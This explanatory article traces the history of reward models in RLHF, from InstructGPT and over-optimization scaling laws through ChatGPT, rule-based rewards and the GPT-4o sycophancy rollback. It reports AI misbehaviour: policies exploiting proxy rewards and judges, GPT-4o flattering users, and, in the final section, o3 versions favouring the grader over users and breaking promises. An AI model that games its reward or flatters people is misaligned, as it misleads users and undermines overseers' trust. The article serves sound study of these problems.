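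Lin, Gao and colleagues found in a 2024 paper on factual accuracy that the usual alignment process often leads to more false claims, and that both SFT and reinforcement learning contribute. InstructGPT's results fit the finding about reinforcement learning better than the one about SFT.

### Other uses of the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the SFT models that they compared with InstructGPT. Judged by loss on held-out demonstrations, the SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, but further passes still improved both their reward model scores and their human ratings. The team therefore trained for 16 passes and picked the final SFT models by reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

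The researchers used the same method to pick versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks written as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Two of the researchers also each spent an hour looking for prompts that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the prompt whose replies the reward model scored highest was used for the "few-shot GPT-3" in the comparisons above.

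This probably made the comparisons fairer, because the baselines also benefited somewhat from the reward model. But picking the best of a few candidates is a very light form of optimization, much weaker than PPO.

### Learning the scorer's mistakes

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B InstructGPT model wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density before giving likely outcomes, which included obliterating the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what a model knows. The reward model may have learned to give hedged replies high scores, and the policy would then have hedged even when the answer was clear.

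The general problem is over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Stiennon and colleagues had already measured it by training summarization policies against an early reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while the reward model still predicted that people would prefer them. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

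### A reward model in place of people

Mapping this effect in detail would take a huge number of human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used InstructGPT's 6B reward model, called the "gold" reward model, in place of human labelers. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers set aside a tenth of them for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

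"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares two ways of optimizing a policy against a proxy reward model, PPO and best-of-*n*. In best-of-*n*, the policy writes *n* replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, without any further training. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the score from the gold reward model, which stood in for human judgment, rose and then fell.

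Simple formulas fit the gold curves. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score is then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, *a* describes how much the policy gains at first, and *b* how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. For best-of-*n*, the peak comes at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. For PPO, the peak comes at *d* = *e*<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup>, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The PPO formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

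Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000.

Larger proxies were safer to optimize against. For PPO, as the proxy grew, *a* stayed about the same and *b* shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but reusing the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

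A 6B policy started with better replies than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's use of a single 6B reward model for policies of every size, although Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, neither near 175 billion parameters.

If developers split the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of *b* *d* log *k*. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. InstructGPT used little of this kind of feedback.

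The gold model only approximates the labelers' judgments, and its design is similar to that of the proxies. Because the experiment measures how a proxy drifts from its gold model, but not how far the gold model's scores drift from what people want, the real problem could be worse than the curves suggest.

### Does the KL penalty help?

In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve its gold score. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

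This seems to conflict with InstructGPT's tuning, where human ratings were poor without a penalty, but both results can hold. OpenAI trained its policies for a fixed number of episodes, and a policy without a penalty may have moved well past its peak by the end. A penalty then helps by limiting how far the policy moves, even if stopping at the right time would have worked equally well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* makes a similarly limited claim, that the penalty prevents "extreme" over-optimization.

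A newer experiment supports the skeptical view. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained against a language model that scores replies (a "judge"), with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies exploited the training judge's errors in similar ways at every weight, according to the scores of a much larger judge used as the gold standard.

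### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

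Moving further from the starting policy helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*. After that, the comparisons contain too little information to determine which of the policy's new replies are better. The limit on *K* should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

They tested the part of the rule about data with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* fit the peak gold score closely, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fit almost as well (0.990 against 0.992), so it is less certain exactly how the score grows than that it grows slowly. The pattern also held with noisy labels, when about a third of them contradicted the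 gold model.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-*n* and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, not PPO, and they used no human labels. Nobody has repeated the measurement on InstructGPT's rankings. OpenAI collected those rankings without a rule of this kind and chose the accompanying penalty by trial and error.

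## What OpenAI has said about reward models in ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a blog post but no research paper. In the post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in how it collected the data.

Those differences came from the move to conversation. Labelers, whom the post calls "AI trainers", wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it with these dialogues. To collect rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and sampled several alternatives, which trainers then ranked. OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings, used PPO to optimize the chatbot against the reward models, and repeated the process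 several times.

Repeating the process may have mattered more than the dialogue format. If OpenAI collected new rankings in each round, as the post seems to imply, the later reward models learned from replies by models already trained with reinforcement learning, whereas InstructGPT's learned mostly from replies by supervised models.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It attributed these problems to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and to "well-known over-optimization issues", for which it cited Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. A reward model that predicted the trainers' judgments perfectly would still have favored long answers, so correcting this preference would require different judgments. Better reward models or lighter optimization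 could reduce over-optimization.

ChatGPT also gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. OpenAI said one reason was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The reward came from what trainers preferred, and a trainer can prefer a false answer without noticing the error.

The post omits the size of the reward models, the number of rankings, how often trainers agreed, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of rounds. ChatGPT's first reward model may well have had 6 billion parameters, like InstructGPT's, but OpenAI has not said so. The InstructGPT figures for agreement and accuracy describe a different set of judgments.

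### Models sold as InstructGPT

OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning to train the InstructGPT models that its customers used for most of 2022. When it announced in January that InstructGPT models were now the default for customers, it called RLHF its "core technique" for training them. It mentioned only in a footnote that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe in a later publication.

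OpenAI published the description that autumn in an index of models for researchers, which it has since taken down. The index listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the main models on sale, under FeedME, a method of supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations and on model-written replies that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003, released on November 28, 2022, was trained with PPO against a reward model. Scale AI, which supplied human feedback for it, drew the same distinction in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* and called the new model "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model".

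FeedME trains a model to imitate replies that people rated 7 out of 7. It leaves out replies with lower ratings and doesn't train a reward model to score replies that nobody has read. FeedME probably used the 1-to-7 grades that InstructGPT's labelers had given, since OpenAI said that the deployed models learned from the same human feedback.

Scale compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were trained differently, on summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions. Given the same prompts, text-davinci-003 wrote outputs about 65% longer. When asked for a single sentence, it averaged 42 words, while text-davinci-002 averaged 23. This fits OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's wordiness, although OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two versions.

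The names misled researchers who were trying to work out what RLHF does to a model. One published an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, about "mode collapse" in text-davinci-002, the model's tendency to settle on very specific answers with unwarranted confidence. The essay's original title attributed this to RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the researcher withdrew the attribution and apologized for helping to spread the mistake. The researcher had spent several months discussing the behavior as an effect of RLHF with dozens of people, and nobody had objected.

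Even after the correction, it was unclear whether a reward model had indirectly influenced text-davinci-002. A reader asked Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, which models had written the top-rated replies used in FeedME. He answered that they came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up behavior shaped by a reward model when it learned to imitate their replies.

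In February 2025, a LessWrong post titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* raised the matter again, calling the episode "a pretty definitive case of lying". A commenter replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that its documentation made the mistake easy and that the company, unlike individual researchers, had done little to clear it up. The post's author then asked for a single example of someone who had read the documentation correctly between January and October 2022, but was less sure about the period after the index appeared.

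Because the footnote said the training method was "slightly different", it is hard to prove that OpenAI lied. But that was a poor description of a method that left out both the reward model and reinforcement learning, which the announcement presented as central. Studies that used text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 as examples of RLHF were using models trained without it.

### How "reward model" became the usual term

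The InstructGPT paper, the January 2022 announcement and the ChatGPT post all explained training in the same order: demonstrations, a reward model, then PPO. The paper and the ChatGPT post also showed it as a three-step diagram. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a widely read explainer, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2022), with Nathan Lambert as first author. It also has three steps. The first differs from OpenAI's in that it is pretraining, with supervised fine-tuning optional, but the second is again to gather data and train a reward model.

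The explainer calls the network a "reward model (RM, also referred to as a preference model)" and then uses both names. In the passage on reinforcement learning, the "preference model" produces a score, and the "reward" is that score minus the KL penalty.

By 2023 the term was familiar enough to play on. Rafailov and colleagues called their paper *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model*. Their method, DPO, applies the ranking loss to the language model itself, without a separate scorer. In place of a reward model's score for a reply *y* to a prompt *x*, it uses

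$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where *π* is the model in training and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the model it started from. This is the same log-ratio that appears in InstructGPT's KL penalty. Training makes the preferred reply in each pair gain probability relative to the other, so the language model ends up with an implied score for any reply.

*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, ranked many scorers with names such as UltraRM-13b and Starling-RM-7B-alpha. It also ranked ordinary chat models acting as judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) used "reward models" as the name for the whole field. Anthropic's early papers had preferred "preference model", but usage shifted there too. On its alignment blog, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) described a model trained to exploit biases in "RLHF reward models".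 The term was still spreading to new designs in November 2026, when *RightDiff* (2026) proposed a way to train "generative reward models", which typically write out a judgment instead of only producing a number.

OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had used "reward model" regularly since 2018, so InstructGPT did not coin the term. Hugging Face's explainer also lists research going back to 2008, when Knox and Stone had people score an agent's actions as it learned, and describes that work, in hindsight, as learning "a reward model". InstructGPT contributed a simple account of the whole procedure, applied to a product, and ChatGPT gave many more people a reason to read it. In the explainer, Hugging Face named ChatGPT as RLHF's latest success and asked it to define the method. Given the timing, ChatGPT probably did more than the InstructGPT paper to spread the term beyond specialists. Among specialists,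 "reward model" would probably have become the standard term anyway, since two of the largest laboratories already used it.

### Rules written in words

The next change OpenAI made public concerned refusals, which it had put off addressing in InstructGPT. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that RLHF made its models much safer, but that they were still brittle and sometimes behaved badly where the instructions to labelers had been too vague.

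OpenAI therefore added what it called rule-based reward models. Each was GPT-4 with a written rubric, and OpenAI did not train it on human comparisons. It classified the policy's replies, for instance as refusals or non-refusals. The policy could then earn reward for refusing prompts that asked for harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. OpenAI used these rewards as an additional signal during PPO, on only some of the training prompts.

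With a rubric, developers can write down what makes a reply good instead of training a reward model to learn it from thousands of rankings by labelers. If the policy refuses too much, they can rewrite a sentence in the rubric without hiring anyone to rank replies again. But someone has to anticipate what the rubric should cover, which is hard for a request to write a good story.

OpenAI published a more detailed version in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Its basic unit is a proposition, a true-or-false statement about a reply, such as that the reply expresses an inability to comply. Rules combine propositions into tiers. When the model should refuse, a refusal without judgmental language is ideal, and a judgmental one ranks lower. A grader model, given a few examples, estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and these probabilities are used to calculate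 the reward.

### The GPT-4o update

In 2025, after a flawed update to ChatGPT, OpenAI described a whole set of reward signals. On April 25, it had finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its responses favored pleasing users over candor. They flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

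OpenAI's first, short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI fine-tunes a model on ideal responses and then runs reinforcement learning with "reward signals from a variety of sources". These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and liked by users. The signals' relative weights also affect the result.

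The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that each look harmless can still do damage together. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of two new signals gives the candid reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9.

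| Weights | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Primary 75%, one new signal 25% | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Primary 50%, two new signals 25% each | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If only one of the new signals is added, the candid reply still scores higher overall. Adding both makes training favor flattery, even though the primary signal's scores for the two replies are unchanged. OpenAI has not published the actual weights it gave the signals, and the update also included changes other than reward signals.

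Clicks also differ from rankings as evidence. InstructGPT's labelers compared replies under written instructions, whereas a ChatGPT user usually reacts to one reply, without instructions, and may like it just because it agrees with them.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but it had none that tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But such trials counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so a model that had learned to get a thumbs-up would tend to do well. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that "the wrong call".

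The LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces GPT-4o's sycophancy directly to training on the thumbs data. OpenAI said only that this feedback had "likely" amplified a shift to which several changes may have contributed. It never said what the primary signal was. A learned reward model like InstructGPT's is a natural guess, but the term "reward model" does not appear in either account.

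### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a single reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff and users noticed a further increase after the launch of GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that "goblin" appeared mostly in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

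The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which could have explained the pattern without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore compared replies written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other replies to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creatures higher. Because the comparison held the task fixed, it is much stronger evidence that the reward was at fault than the usage figures are.

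OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them, so the company concluded that the habit had transferred. It also described how such a habit can reinforce itself. The reward makes the word more common, developers reuse some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model starts out with the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further searches turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

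OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. It had already begun training GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but its responses mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4's did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, against mentioning them.

Ouyang and colleagues had only suspected that a preference in the rankings caused InstructGPT's excessive hedging. Here OpenAI found that the reward was responsible and could remove it, which is easier when separate signals reward separate qualities. The company again wrote "reward signal" throughout, so the Nerdy reward could have been a learned reward model, a chat model with a rubric or something else.

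### Graders in place of a reward model

OpenAI has disclosed less about the source of the reward in its recent documents than it did in the 2022 post. It wrote in the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that its models learn through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The section mentions neither a reward model nor human rankings. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credited better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning" and wrote that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. It did not specify who or what does the grading.

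OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card still lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure for European regulators, adds that the company may train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and that outside vendors create data for it. Neither document shows whether any of this material trains a reward model. The European form covers the content used for training and has no question about rewards.

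Models can also learn to pursue the grader's approval. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports the impression that the model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this more carefully on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They found that later versions increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of those of users or developers. In the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they report that a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after learning from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty.
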